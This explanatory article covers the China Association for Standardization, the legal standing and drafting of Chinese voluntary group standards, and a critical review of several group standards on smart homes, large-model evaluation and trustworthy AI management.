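# The China Association for Standardization and its group standards for AI and large models

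## The association and the legal standing of its standards, 1978 to 2019

The China Association for Standardization (中国标准化协会) is a national society of organisations and individuals who work on technical standards. It also issues its own standards, which are numbered T/CAS followed by a serial number and a year. T stands for group standard (团体标准), a voluntary standard issued by a society, association or industry alliance, and CAS stands for the association. Some of these standards concern artificial intelligence, including large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for large pre-trained systems such as language models. Although the association is close to the state, its standards are not government rules and do not by themselves oblige anyone to do anything.

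### What the association is

The association was founded in 1978, but the month is uncertain. Wikipedia's article *中国标准化协会* gives both September and March, citing a 1992 reference book for March.

*PRC Standards System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the association as a public society approved by the Ministry of Civil Affairs and led by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). China created SAMR, a ministry, in 2018 by merging three older regulators, and its responsibilities range from monopolies to drug safety. The association also belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for scientific societies.

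The Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance's *团体标准化发展联盟简介*, a profile of this alliance of standard-setting societies from about November 2017, shows more clearly how the two overseers divide the work. It describes the science association as the association's supervising body and the association as attached to the quality inspection ministry, one of the three regulators that SAMR absorbed a few months later. The association is therefore a non-profit legal person with its own members, and a ministry oversees it.

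ANSI puts the association's membership at over 30,000 individuals and 400 institutions across 30 provinces. Its guide is undated but mentions an event from January 2019, so the text is later than that, though the membership count could be older.

The association holds seminars, trains standardization officials, studies standards law and policy, and deals with standards bodies abroad. It also provides certification services. According to the alliance's profile, the association runs the secretariats of several national technical committees, the expert groups that draft national standards. It hosts the magazine *China Standardization* with a state institute. Some of its work goes through branches that outside bodies set up and lead. In 2017, for example, it let the commercial arm of China's trade promotion council organise a branch for trade in services. More than 60 organisations co-founded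 the branch, according to the association's *中国标准化协会服务贸易分会简介*.

Several other bodies have similar names or similar work:

- The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is the government's standards body. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it up in 2001, and SAMR administers it. SAC issues national standards and represents China in the International Organization for Standardization.
- The China National Institute of Standardization is a research institute directly under SAMR, with over 500 staff by ANSI's count.
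- The China Electronics Standardization Institute belongs to the industry ministry and, as the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Electronics Standardization Institute* records, goes back to 1963. It runs the secretariat of the national subcommittee for AI standards.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's research academy, shares the association's English initials and has no role in issuing T/CAS standards.

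TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the safety standards for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides its work, according to *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*, a guide from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The same guide places the association under SAMR's leadership and SAC's guidance.

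### The kinds of standard

China's current Standardization Law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), provides for five kinds of standard and divides national standards into two types.

| Kind | Who issues it | Does it bind by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes |
| National, recommended (GB/T) | SAC | No |
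| Sector | Ministries under the State Council, which file it with SAC | No |
| Local | Provincial standards authorities, and cities with their approval | No |
| Group (T/ and the issuer's code) | Societies, associations, chambers of commerce, federations, industry technology alliances | No |
| Enterprise | A company, alone or with others | No |

Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The law limits such standards to protecting health, life and property, national security and the environment, and to meeting the basic needs of economic and social management, unless other laws or State Council decisions provide otherwise. The state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended standards. It also issues guidance documents, coded GB/Z, which are not binding either.

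A recommended national standard therefore has more authority than a T/CAS standard because a state body backs it, but a company can ignore either one without breaking the law.

### From no legal status to a place in the law

Group standards are a recent addition to this list. The State Council's reform plan, *深化标准化工作改革方案* (March 2015), stated that they had no legal status in China, although they were common internationally. Government bodies led the writing of all national, sector and local standards, of which there were around 100,000. Some 70 percent of these covered ordinary products and services, and the State Council thought that market players should have written many of them. A national standard took three years on average to develop. Nearly 2,000 standards had the same name as another, in some cases with conflicting technical requirements.

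Under the plan, government standards would secure the basics, while group and enterprise standards would make Chinese products more competitive. Societies and alliances would not need an administrative licence to issue standards, which is why no government office has to approve a T/CAS standard before it is published. Market competition would separate good standards from bad ones.

In June 2015, SAC chose 39 national societies for a pilot, from fields with active markets and fast-changing technology. The association took part and, according to the alliance's profile, was the lead unit.

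According to the same profile, the association had already begun writing group standards on a trial basis in 2001, on SAC's instructions, and in 2014 it joined an earlier pilot under the China Association for Science and Technology. The profile should be read with some caution because it is close to self-description, as the association's own secretariat ran the alliance. It also mentions no specific standard from those years. Still, the claim is specific, and if it is right, the association spent about fourteen years on standards that had, in the State Council's words, no legal status.

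The pilot did not go smoothly. The profile is frank about this:

- Companies, government offices and testing bodies gave the new standards little recognition and seldom used them.
- Societies lacked trained staff and found it hard to control the quality of what they wrote.
- The route from a group standard to a national one was incomplete.
- Nobody had yet assessed whether it was risky to let foreign companies take part in Chinese group standards, or lead them.

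The pilot societies proposed the alliance in December 2016 to work on these problems together, and the association drafted the plan for it.

In May 2016 the government opened a public website for group standards, ttbz.org.cn, managed by the China National Institute of Standardization. On 13 August that year ANSI found 120 registered organisations there and a little over 157 finished standards. A year later China Daily's *Industry bodies to set new standards* (2017) reported 723 registered groups. Group standards were attractive partly because most took six to ten months to write, while a national standard took two years on average (the State Council had said three years).

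Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Development Characteristics and Trends of Chinese Association Standards*, counted over 100,000 group standards and more than 8,000 issuing organisations. They report that some issuers have no specialist staff and chase quantity. Publication peaks every December, perhaps because of year-end performance reviews. Among 763 service standards from the ten most active issuers, 21 standards had been published in 118 separate parts. These findings are not about the association in particular, but they do mean that a listing on the platform is weak evidence of quality.

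### What the law and the 2019 provisions require

The legislature revised the Standardization Law after three readings in 2017. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* records the vote as 148 to 1. The revised law took effect on 1 January 2018 and brought group standards into the statutory system for the first time.

Article 18, the central provision, encourages societies, associations, chambers of commerce, federations and industry technology alliances to bring market players together to write standards that meet market and innovation needs. An organization's members may agree to adopt the resulting standard, or the organization may offer it to others for voluntary use. The process must be open, transparent and fair, and the organization must support the standard with investigation, testing and argument. SAC and the relevant ministries "regulate, guide and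 supervise" the work, according to SESEC's English translation, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017).

Under Article 21, the technical requirements of a group standard "shall not be lower than those of mandatory national standards", and the state encourages societies to exceed the recommended standards as well. The required minimum is only as strict as the mandatory standards, and Article 21 sets no minimum for subjects that no mandatory standard covers.

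Wang and colleagues also worry that some group standards cover matters the state should handle, because "safety" is among their most frequent keywords. The state is supposed to set basic safety requirements, and those that affect life, property or national security belong in mandatory standards.

Enforcement takes place after a group standard is published. If the standard falls below the required minimum, the standards authority orders the society to correct it. If the society refuses, an authority at provincial level or above abolishes the standard and announces this on the public platform. The same procedure applies when a society does not number its standards properly, except that the authority cancels the number instead of abolishing the standard.

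The law requires free public access to the text of mandatory standards (Article 17) but not to the text of group standards. Under Article 27, a company must make public the number and name of each standard it follows. The law also sets up a system of self-declaration for group standards and encourages, but does not require, societies to publish through the platform. The Shenzhen Housing and Construction Bureau's *名词解释*, a local list of definitions, goes further and says that societies should declare their standards on the platform, but a declaration can consist of a number and a title. The China Association for Standardization claims copyright in its texts. The notice at the front of its *团体标准版权管理指南* (2021), itself a T/CAS standard, forbids anyone to copy the document or post it online without permission, except as national law allows. A company can therefore announce that it complies with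 a T/CAS standard in force while outsiders have no free way to read the requirements.

Three government bodies announced more detailed trial rules on 26 December 2017, days before the law took effect (ANSI, *China Releases Management Regulations for Association Standards*, 2018). SAC and the Ministry of Civil Affairs released the final provisions on 9 January 2019 (ANSI, *China Releases Finalized Version of Management Regulation for Association Standards*, 2019).

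The final provisions let a society apply to have its standard converted into a national, sector or local one, but leave responsibility for it with the issuer. The Xiamen Administration for Market Regulation's *厦门市市场监督管理局关于进一步做好团体标准企业标准有关工作的意见*, which applies the provisions in that city, makes societies responsible for the content of their standards and the consequences of using them.

The association has also helped draft a national code of good practice for societies. SAC's *Association Standardization Code for Good Practice* (2026), a draft for comment from July 2026, lists it as a drafter alongside SAMR and the China National Institute of Standardization.

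### What "voluntary" means in practice

Suppose that a T/CAS standard sets a minimum accuracy for customer-service chatbots. A company whose chatbot falls short may keep selling it, and no inspector can fine the company for missing the threshold. This changes once another instrument refers to the standard.

A contract is the simplest way to make a group standard binding. If a company promises a bank that its chatbot meets the standard and it does not, the company has breached the contract. A public buyer can likewise make conformity a condition of a tender and reject bids that do not meet it. To get and keep a certification mark, a company must meet the standard, and customers may then insist on the mark. A regulation can also cite a group standard and require companies to follow it. The duty then comes from the regulation, and the standard supplies only the technical content.

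According to SESEC's summary, Article 29 of the 2019 provisions encourages ministries and local governments to use group standards in industrial policy, administration, government procurement, testing, certification and bidding. This gives the association a considerable opportunity, because it both issues standards and offers certification. If enough tenders require a standard, it can become hard to avoid in its market even though it remains legally voluntary.

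A company can also bind itself to a standard without a contract that mentions it, by publicly declaring that it follows the standard. Under Article 36 of the Standardization Law, the company then bears civil liability if its products or services do not meet the standard's technical requirements. If the chatbot company announces on its website that it follows the T/CAS standard, a customer who suffers a loss because the product does not conform may have a claim. The legal risk is smaller than under a mandatory standard, where a failure to comply can also bring administrative penalties, an entry in the company's credit record and, in the worst cases, prosecution.

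Article 22 of the law prohibits using standards to obstruct the free movement of goods and services or to exclude or restrict competition, and the 2019 provisions place such cases under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Without these rules, a few large suppliers could write their own products' features into a group standard, persuade buyers to include it in their tenders, and shut out other suppliers.

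## How the association's standards are drafted and by whom, since 2018

The China Association for Standardization prints a statement of its drafting rules at the front of its standards. According to the version in T/CAS 979—2024, a smart-home specification, any group or individual in China may propose a standard or a revision and take part in the work. The association opens each draft to public comment, and at least 75 percent of the experts and members at the review meeting must vote for it.

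### From proposal to publication

The statement refers to a fuller set of rules, the 中国标准化协会标准管理办法, which do not seem to be available online. They probably follow the usual sequence of stages, because SAC scores the bodies that issue group standards, and its scoring table, *团体标准组织综合绩效评价指标体系* (2024), makes written rules for every stage a basic condition.

SESEC's *Association Standardization* (2026), an English translation of the draft national code of good practice (GB/T 20004), describes the stages in more detail. The table compares the association's statement with this draft code.

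| Stage | The association's statement | The 2026 draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Open to any group or individual in China | At least three members put it forward |
| Project approval | Not covered | Five or more reviewers assess it, then the society's decision-making body votes |
| Drafting | Open to any group or individual in China | A working group analyses, tests and verifies the technical figures |
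| Comment | Open to the public | Generally 30 days or more, including on the group standards platform |
| Technical review | 75 percent of those at the meeting vote in favour | Seven or more experts, an odd number, with three-quarters in favour |
| Approval | Not covered | The decision-making body votes again |
| Publication | The association publishes the standard | Basic details go on the platform, and preferably the full text |
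| Periodic review | Users may send suggestions for a revision | Generally at least every three years |

How strict the 75 percent rule is in practice depends on who attends the vote. The association's statement sets no minimum attendance and does not bar the drafters or their colleagues from voting, though the full rules may well include both restrictions.

The draft code bars drafters, and experts from their organisations, from taking part when a society approves a project and when it reviews the finished text. On a panel of seven, six would have to agree, because five votes (71 percent) would not be enough. In the decision-making body, which may be the society's council or secretariat, three-quarters of the members must normally take part and three-quarters of the votes must be in favour, so the support of 56 percent of all members can be enough.

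### A worked example: smart-home projects

T/CAS 979—2024 covers the design, installation and servicing of smart-home "scenes", in which several devices work together. For example, when someone gets up at night, a sensor turns on a warm light at 30 percent brightness. The association issued the standard on 28 November 2024, and it took effect the same day. The full text is on the group standards platform.

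Some of its requirements are precise:

- Devices must respond within one second over a wireless connection, or half a second over a wired one.
- Scenes must keep working without a network connection, and each product must have a control on the device itself that works offline.
- Power cables must have a cross-section of at least 2.5 square millimetres, and signal cables must run more than 0.3 metres from any parallel power cable.
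- The manufacturer must get the user's permission before a software update, and a failed update must restore the earlier version automatically.
- Products must meet the mandatory national standards, and information security must meet GB/T 35273—2020, a recommended national standard on personal information.

A group standard can give a recommended national standard more force. For example, a company that promises to follow T/CAS 979—2024 also promises to follow GB/T 35273—2020.

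Other requirements are too vague to check. Networks should not drop out "often" and systems should not crash "often", but the standard gives no number for either. It has no test methods, even for the response times, and its acceptance procedure mostly refers back to the project's own design. The draft code requires a specification to include verification methods, so a standard like this one would presumably need more work.

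More than half of the document is an annex of 17 household scenes, each with product lists at three levels. For "romantic mode" in the dining room, the basic level lists one kind of product (smart lighting), the middle level three and the top level twelve, including smart candles, a smart dining table and a smart wine cabinet. The annex is informative, so it does not oblige anyone to buy or install these products, but it reads like a sales catalogue. The main text requires manufacturers to have the annex's forms ready before they talk to a customer.

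The annex also has mistakes. In one bathroom scene, music starts when a sensor detects "lobbying" (游说) flowing through the pipe, evidently a typo for the similar-sounding 有水, "there is water". This small error got past public comment and a review meeting, which suggests that few people read the annex closely.

The foreword names 20 drafting organisations and 33 individual drafters. All 20 organisations are companies, and one of them, 中家院（北京）检测认证有限公司, is a testing and certification firm. The foreword does not describe what the other 19 sell, so it does not show exactly how many have products in the annex. Several of their names suggest that they do, including those of a maker of smart kitchen appliances (深圳火王智能厨电), a shading company (广东创明遮阳科技), a security company (王力安防科技) and a home furnishings company (志邦家居). Kitchens, shading and security each have a table in the annex.

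The list includes no consumer group, university, research institute or government body, and no obvious user of these systems, such as a property developer. The foreword does not give the 33 individuals' employers, so some could work for organizations not on the list, though nothing in the text indicates this. Consumers could have commented on the draft, but the published standard does not record whether any did or what changed as a result.

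The companies also wrote rules that protect buyers. These cover offline control and software updates, and one clause requires manufacturers to stock enough spare parts when a new design makes the old ones incompatible. A consumer group would probably have asked for much the same, though it might also have wanted a specific number instead of "often".

### Who pays, and what drafters gain

No clear public record shows who pays for T/CAS standards. Under one common arrangement, used by the intelligent transport association (中国智能交通协会, 2022), the money may come from the drafting organisations, the association itself or outside sponsors, and a project must have funding before it can apply. If the China Association for Standardization works in a similar way, the companies named in a standard's foreword may also have paid for the drafting, but this is a guess.

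Under SAC's scoring table, any issuing body must publish its fees and spending, use the fees only for drafting, and collect no more than the drafting costs. It may not charge for a place among the drafters, a signature or a position in the list of names. SAC presumably banned the sale of list positions because some people wanted to buy them.

The draft code goes further by requiring the society itself to pay for drafting. It also bans indirect charges, such as a "consulting fee" that the lead drafter collects from the other participants. But it allows member donations and provides for "voluntary donation fees of participating organizations" in a society's project accounts. A donation from a company helping to draft the standard could work much like a participation fee, and the code has no obvious way to distinguish the two.

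An organisation that helps draft a standard is named in it and can use this in advertising. It also influences the requirements and learns them before its competitors do. If the standard later appears in tenders, this head start could be worth more than the publicity.

Testing firms have a commercial reason to help draft standards. T/CAS 979—2024 requires the devices in a smart-home scene to have passed testing or certification, and a testing and certification firm helped write it. The standard does not direct this business to that firm or any other, but it increases demand for the kind of service the firm sells.

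### The criticism

Complaints about group standards are mostly about quantity, quality and motive. The introduction to the draft code, which comes from inside the standards system, describes the standards as "many but not refined" and "fast but not excellent", and calls these problems increasingly prominent. Wang and colleagues also found that some issuers chase quantity.

The draft's prohibitions give some idea of the other complaints. Societies may not write a standard for an individual company, leave the work to a small number of experts, outsource it to a third party, or copy other standards. They also may not require a company to help draft a standard, pay a fee or buy training before it can use the standard. These prohibitions don't prove that the practices are common, but the drafters presumably had cases in mind.

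An example of the marketing problem comes from a different society, the China Mobile Communications Association (中国移动通信联合会). In August 2026 it issued three AI standards, two on how well companies use or supply AI and one on the skills of people who work in the field. A publicity item, 中华网's *三项AI团体标准正式发布，北京新场景科技评估中心作为参编起草单位参与标准研制* (2026), announced them on behalf of a Beijing assessment firm that had helped draft the first two. It also said the firm was already selling assessments based on these standards, and described the assessments as third-party evaluation.

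The drafting appears to have been genuine. Research institutes linked to the industry ministry led it, the work took over a year, and more than 50 experts attended a technical meeting in April 2026. But customers who pay for a third-party evaluation may not realise that the evaluator helped decide what counts as a good score.

There seems to be no published criticism of the China Association for Standardization by name, but this is weak evidence in its favour because few outsiders examine individual group standards. T/CAS 979—2024 has weaknesses, but it is only one standard, and the association's others may be better or worse.

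### The reply, and the tighter rules

Defenders of group standards can argue that they are quick to produce, which matters for smart-home products because the products change quickly. They can also argue that a committee would write a worse standard without industry experts, since the people who know why a smart lock loses its connection mostly work for companies that make smart locks. Open comment and the 75 percent vote are meant to keep these experts' interests in check.

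I think the first two points are stronger than the third.

 Speed and expertise are real advantages, whereas open comment helps only if someone outside the industry reads the draft and replies.

Societies first tried to regulate themselves. In March 2017, the founders of the Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance met and discussed a self-discipline pact, and the alliance planned a committee on good practice. The state then became more involved. On 23 February 2022, SAC released opinions on improving the quality of group standards (SESEC, 2022). According to Shanghai's market regulator, 17 departments issued them jointly (上海市市场监督管理局, 2022).

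SAC also began a pilot that year to grade the issuing bodies. Shanghai's regulator told district offices to look for societies that issued standards without registering on the national or city platforms. It also planned to adapt SAC's indicators to local conditions.

The SAC scoring table described above, in place by August 2024, includes some basic conditions that earn no points, such as having at least three full-time standards staff, no penalty for illegal fees in the past three years, and no more than 30 percent overlap between a standard's technical requirements and existing standards. Among the items that do earn points, handling public comments properly earns one and verifying the technical figures by experiment earns two. Getting standards used in testing, evaluation and certification earns up to eight, and a standard that sells over 1,000 copies earns four. Use is a fair sign that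 a standard is worth having, but a society can gain more points by promoting its standards than by listening to objections.

The 2026 draft code puts more weight on procedure. It would replace two guidance documents from 2016 and 2018, and apart from the voting and fee rules its main requirements are these:

- Small companies, public-interest organisations, ordinary consumers and foreign-invested companies that are members must be able to take part on equal terms.
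- The core technical content may not overlap with existing standards by more than 30 percent, and technical requirements must be verifiable.
- A standard may not contain brand names, and one used for evaluations may not name the evaluator or set its fees.
- Societies must have an appeals procedure and rules on conflicts of interest, and must keep paid services sufficiently independent of the approval and review of standards.
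- If a society authorises another body to test or certify against its standards, it must set requirements for that body's independence.

The last rule would not clearly cover the Beijing assessment firm. It applies to assessors that a society entrusts or authorises, and may not cover a drafter that starts its own service without asking the society.

Societies would score themselves out of 100, with 60 as the pass mark, and some failures, such as charging signature fees, would mean an automatic fail. Under the draft, a society that does not meet a mandatory requirement must suspend or end its standards work. The code is only a recommended standard, however, so enforcing this rule would need support from the law or a regulator. The text is also unfinished in places. For example, one passage requires self-evaluation every year and another every three years.

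The association would be graded under a code that it helped write, which is a milder version of the assessment firm's position. According to the China National Institute of Standardization's *Association Standardization Code for Good Practice GBT 20004 2026 Explaination notes* (2026), the institute led the drafting, and the group leader, Zhu Xianghua, designed the framework and wrote the chapter on how societies should manage their standards work. The drafters completed the text on 28 May 2026, and it was still a draft for comment in July. It is unclear whether SAC has issued a final version since.

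## The association's standards on AI systems and large models, to 2026

T/CAS standards on AI systems and large models are hard to find, even by title. Chinese-language searches return standards from at least nine other societies but none from the China Association for Standardization. The search terms were artificial intelligence (人工智能), large models (大模型), generative AI (生成式) and AI agents (智能体), programs that use a model to carry out tasks.

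The association may still have issued such standards. A keyword search can miss a standard whose title uses "trustworthy" (可信) or "algorithm" (算法) instead, and a thorough check would mean going through the group standards platform's catalogue and the association's own website. The association also doesn't have to publish the texts of its standards, so a T/CAS standard on large models could be in force with almost no trace of it online.

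The record is thin, so outsiders can check little. A bank that received a bid citing such a standard would have to get the text from the association or the bidder before it could evaluate the citation. It is also unclear who drafted any such standards and whether any certificate or tender relies on one.

The association's most relevant standard with an open text is its smart-home specification, T/CAS 979—2024. It covers products and their installation, so it gives little idea of how the association would assess a language model. The requirements below come from other societies' standards, not the association's, but they show what a Chinese group standard on AI can look like.

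### A large-model standard with an open text

The Internet Society of China issued *Technical requirements and testing methods for large-scale pre-trained model* (T/ISC 0076—2025) on 14 March 2025. The foreword lists 22 drafting organisations, with China Mobile first. The others include Huawei, Baidu, several AI chip makers, the state oil company Sinopec, and two research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The standard is meant for people who design, develop, evaluate or use large models.

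It defines a large model as a deep-learning model that is trained on a large amount of data, has a complex architecture, can handle complex tasks and generalises to some extent. According to a note, such models generally have at least 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That is a low threshold, since the biggest open models have thousands of times as many.

The first half of the standard covers the whole system around a model, from chips to applications. Many of its requirements are easy to check and very easy to meet. A system must support at least two types of chip, one storage medium and one deep-learning framework (the software library in which developers build models). An ordinary gaming laptop would meet the chip and storage requirements. Some of the training requirements are harder to meet, such as resuming an interrupted run and splitting training across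 machines.

The examples in these clauses include the drafters' own products. The frameworks listed include Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, and the ways to connect chips include MTLink, from the chip maker Moore Threads. The harm is probably small, because the clauses also list competing products such as PyTorch and Nvidia's NVLink and don't require any particular one. Still, the 2026 draft code of good practice would ban brand names in group standards, which would affect text like this.

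The editing is careless in places. The definition of "fine-tuning" (training an existing model further for a narrower purpose) is copied word for word from the definition of "large-model system", so it describes infrastructure, data and applications. An annex lists MATH, a well-known set of competition problems, as having 125,000 questions, ten times the real number. The wrong definition is the more serious mistake because a later clause requires systems to support fine-tuning.

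### Working out a score

The second half of the standard is a method for evaluating the model itself. The tester first chooses the type of model, then the abilities and tasks to test, a metric for each task, and finally the datasets. The tester then combines the results into a weighted average.

Suppose that a company wants to score a customer-service model on three tasks: sorting complaints from other messages, summarising conversations, and solving arithmetic problems.

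For the sorting task, the standard's table of metrics prescribes accuracy, the share of all messages that the model classifies correctly. Suppose 520 of 1,000 messages are complaints. The model flags 450 of the complaints, wrongly flags 50 of the 480 other messages, and correctly leaves 430 unflagged. Its accuracy is (450 + 430) / 1,000, or 88 percent.

Accuracy works here because the two groups are about the same size. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were complaints, a model that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate but miss every complaint. The usual remedy is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are complaints with the share of complaints that the model catches. In the first example, these shares are 90 and 86.5 percent, and F1 is 88.2 percent. The standard defines F1 in an annex but doesn't assign it to any task in its table. The table assigns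 a metric called METEOR to text rewriting, which the annex doesn't define.

For summaries, the table allows human scoring as well as automatic metrics. People give each answer one to five points each for relevance, completeness, usefulness and coherence. The tester averages the points for each criterion, then takes the mean of the four averages.

The scoring descriptions have gaps. An answer gets four points for usefulness if more than 80 percent of it is useful, three if more than 60 percent is, and two if more than 80 percent is useless, so an answer that is half useful fits none of these. The completeness scale is generous, since an answer that leaves out 60 percent of the information still gets three points out of five.

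Say the model gets 60 percent of the arithmetic problems right. To combine the three results, the tester has to convert the 4.0 to a percentage. Neither the procedure nor the scoring annex gives a formula. Dividing by five gives 80 percent, while treating one point as zero, which is just as reasonable, gives 75 percent.

The tester also chooses the weights, according to how much each task matters. With 80 percent for the summaries, the same model can get quite different totals:

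| Weight on sorting, summaries and arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|
| One third each | 76.0 |
| 50, 40 and 10 percent | 82.0 |
| 20, 20 and 60 percent | 69.6 |

All three totals follow the method, which sets no pass mark. If a supplier advertised a score of 82 under T/ISC 0076—2025, a buyer would learn very little from it without knowing the tasks, datasets and weights used. The method is more useful to a buyer who tests several models in the same way, because the buyer can then give more weight to the tasks that matter most to its work.

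Another weakness is the choice of test questions. The annex recommends public datasets, including GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 primary-school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Strong models now get nearly all of them right, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Developers can also train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score without making it better at anything else. The standard calls for testers to build their own dataset when none exists for a task, but it doesn't require them to keep any questions secret.

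### Safety, fairness and stability

The safety items in the same table do concern how a model behaves. They cover robustness, stability, transparency, fairness and traceability, but for most of them the only result is whether the model "supports" the item.

Fairness shows the problem with this. A model should give consistent results for people who differ in traits such as ethnicity, belief, sex or age. Suppose a tester asks 2,000 pairs of loan questions in which only the applicant's sex differs, and the model's advice changes in 40 pairs, or 2 percent. The standard doesn't specify whether 2 percent counts as a yes or a no, so two honest testers could report opposite results.

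Two of the safety items produce a number. One is the attack success rate. If 30 of 1,000 attempts to make the model misbehave succeed, the rate is 3 percent. There is no maximum permitted rate. There is also no fixed set of attacks, so a tester can get a lower rate by using easier ones. The other is FActScore, which splits a long answer into single facts and checks each against a reliable source such as Wikipedia. If the source supports 44 of 50 facts, the score is 88 percent. This is probably the most informative of the safety measures, though the score depends on how well the source covers the subject.

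Most of the safety requirements for the system around the model are in AIIA/PG 0074-2022, which T/ISC 0076—2025 cites for infrastructure, data, models and services. The clause also says a system needs content safety, but it neither sets nor cites a requirement for it. This omission is odd because harmful or forbidden content is Chinese regulators' main worry about chatbots.

Stability is one of the few subjects on which a comparison with a T/CAS standard is possible. T/CAS 979—2024 requires that smart-home systems not crash "often". T/ISC 0076—2025 includes a yes-or-no check of whether a model runs continuously and gives stable results when the time of the request or the settings change. Neither sets a numerical threshold for stability. The association's standard does set limits on response times, but it gives no method for testing them. The Internet Society's standard describes many tests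 but rarely sets limits. The comparison is rough because a smart light and a language model can fail in very different ways.

The China Electronics Standardization Association (中国电子工业标准化技术协会, CESA) has a standard closer in subject, T/CESA 1436.1-2025. According to the scope line in CESA's *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025), it sets out dimensions, tasks, metrics and methods for evaluating language models and is meant to guide testing bodies. T/ISC 0076—2025 has a wider audience and also covers image, speech and mixed models. The CESA scope line gives no specific metrics or thresholds, so it does not establish whether CESA's standard deals with stability any better.

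### A standard for the organisation instead of the model

*Guidelines on security and trustworthy management of artificial intelligence integrated applications* (2024) lets a company promise to manage AI well, regardless of how its model scores. The standard, numbered T/CFEII 0019—2024, comes from the China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry (中国电子信息行业联合会). Its 15 drafters are more varied than those of the smart-home standard. Three are universities, among them Tsinghua's school of public policy, and one is a state research centre for industrial information security. The companies include Baidu, Ant Group and SenseTime.

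The guide defines trustworthiness as the ability of a system to meet the expectations of those with a stake in it, in a way that others can verify. It has twelve principles, including fairness, privacy, human control and low environmental impact, and turns them into duties for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI:

- The people who review a project's safety should be independent of those who develop and deploy the model.
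- The organisation should test for harmful output before launch, and again after retraining or a major change.
- Humans should take part in key decisions, and there should be an emergency stop.
- If a system exceeds the level of risk that the organisation can tolerate, the organisation should shut it down at once.

The guide also recommends training with human feedback to bring a model closer to mainstream values. For training data, it refers to the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which fall under TC260.

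An auditor could check many of these duties from records, such as whether there is an independent reviewer and whether a test report predates the launch. But the auditor couldn't establish from the guide how safe the system is. On fairness, for instance, the organisation should, under the guide, choose its own measures, test for differences before launch and have a third party do so too, and keep the differences within an "acceptable range". With the loan questions above, the company would decide for itself whether 2 percent is acceptable.

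That is still better than a bare yes or no in one respect: the company has to commit to a measure and keep monitoring it. A buyer could ask to see both the measure and the results. The guide would also work reasonably well with a technical standard. The guide would require companies to test and the standard would supply the tests, but somebody would still have to set the limits.

The guide has no scores or pass mark. Its introduction assigns assessment to two companion standards, one for AI systems and one for the organisations that develop or use them. It also tells organisations to follow three international standards on risk and AI management and obtain "relevant certification". A company could not follow this instruction in full, because one of the three, ISO 31000, is general guidance on risk and organisations cannot be certified against it.

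### Who writes the large-model standards

There seems to be no published ranking of issuers by number of large-model standards, but CESA has the most among those whose lists are easy to find. Seven of its standards numbered 2025 have "large model" in the title, and others cover related subjects. A CESA notice from May 2024 announced a guide to managing AI models from design to retirement, and CESA's *《智能医疗 跨队列数据处理平台 第 5 部分：队列数据共享接口模型》等 24 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025) includes a standard on dataset quality. The seven large-model standards and a related one on agent platforms come from the list of 13 standards above and from CESA's *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025). The descriptions in this table are from their scope lines.

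| Number | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| T/CESA 1436.1-2025 | Language models | Evaluation by testing bodies |
| T/CESA 1437.1-2025 | Models for the power industry | Evaluation, including of vision and forecasting models |
| T/CESA 1438-2025 | Models for school education | Technical requirements for design and deployment |
| T/CESA 1439-2025 | Models for finance and tax work | Data, development and evaluation |
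| T/CESA 1459-2025 | Models for government services | Functions that a system must have |
| T/CESA 1460-2025 | Running language models | Functions and performance of the deployment system |
| T/CESA 1461-2025 | Platforms for building agents | Development, components, management and interfaces |
| T/CESA 1462-2025 | Models for the financial sector | Development, use and evaluation |

CESA therefore appears to specialise in applying models in particular industries and in the hardware and software that run them. It also works closely with the state's standards experts. In CESA's *2025 年第一批团体标准项目汇总表*, a list of new projects, Beijing Normal University leads the school-education standard, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which houses the national AI subcommittee's secretariat, is listed second. The project was planned to take six months, which fits the usual argument that group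 standards are quick to develop.

The Internet Society of China has written more general standards on models and their uses. It issued *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios based on large scale model* on 26 December 2025, after T/ISC 0076—2025.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association concentrates on testing. It has a standard called *Test methods for medical large-scale model application* (2025), and in February 2026 it published a draft called *Agent capability grading and evaluation method*. A Shanghai company, 上海库帕思科技, led the drafting of the agent standard, and the association was among the drafters. According to the drafting note, tests of a model's basic abilities can't establish whether an agent achieves a business goal and follows the rules on the way, so the tester needs a realistic task. The argument is good and also applies to T/ISC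 0076—2025, whose listed tasks are mostly separate exercises such as translation or sorting text.

Regional bodies write standards for their own industries. Three societies in Sichuan and Chongqing, two for finance and one for payment and clearing, jointly issued the *Evaluation guide for Large Language Model in financial applications* (2025) on 25 December 2025. Each society gave the guide its own number, so a count by number would treat it as three standards. The guide covers the same subject as T/CESA 1462-2025, but the titles alone don't show how much of the content overlaps.

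An issuer can be small and have no connection to AI. In June 2025 a youth innovation and entrepreneurship association in Conghua, a district of Guangzhou, issued *Ethical design specifications for generative artificial intelligence* (2025). It covers every kind of generative AI system, from design to use. Its drafters are four colleges and universities and one company, all apparently from Zhejiang, a different province. Its cover has the same T/ prefix as a standard from a national society, so a customer who sees only the number could easily give it too much weight. The drafters may still know the subject well, and a small issuer can publish a good standard.

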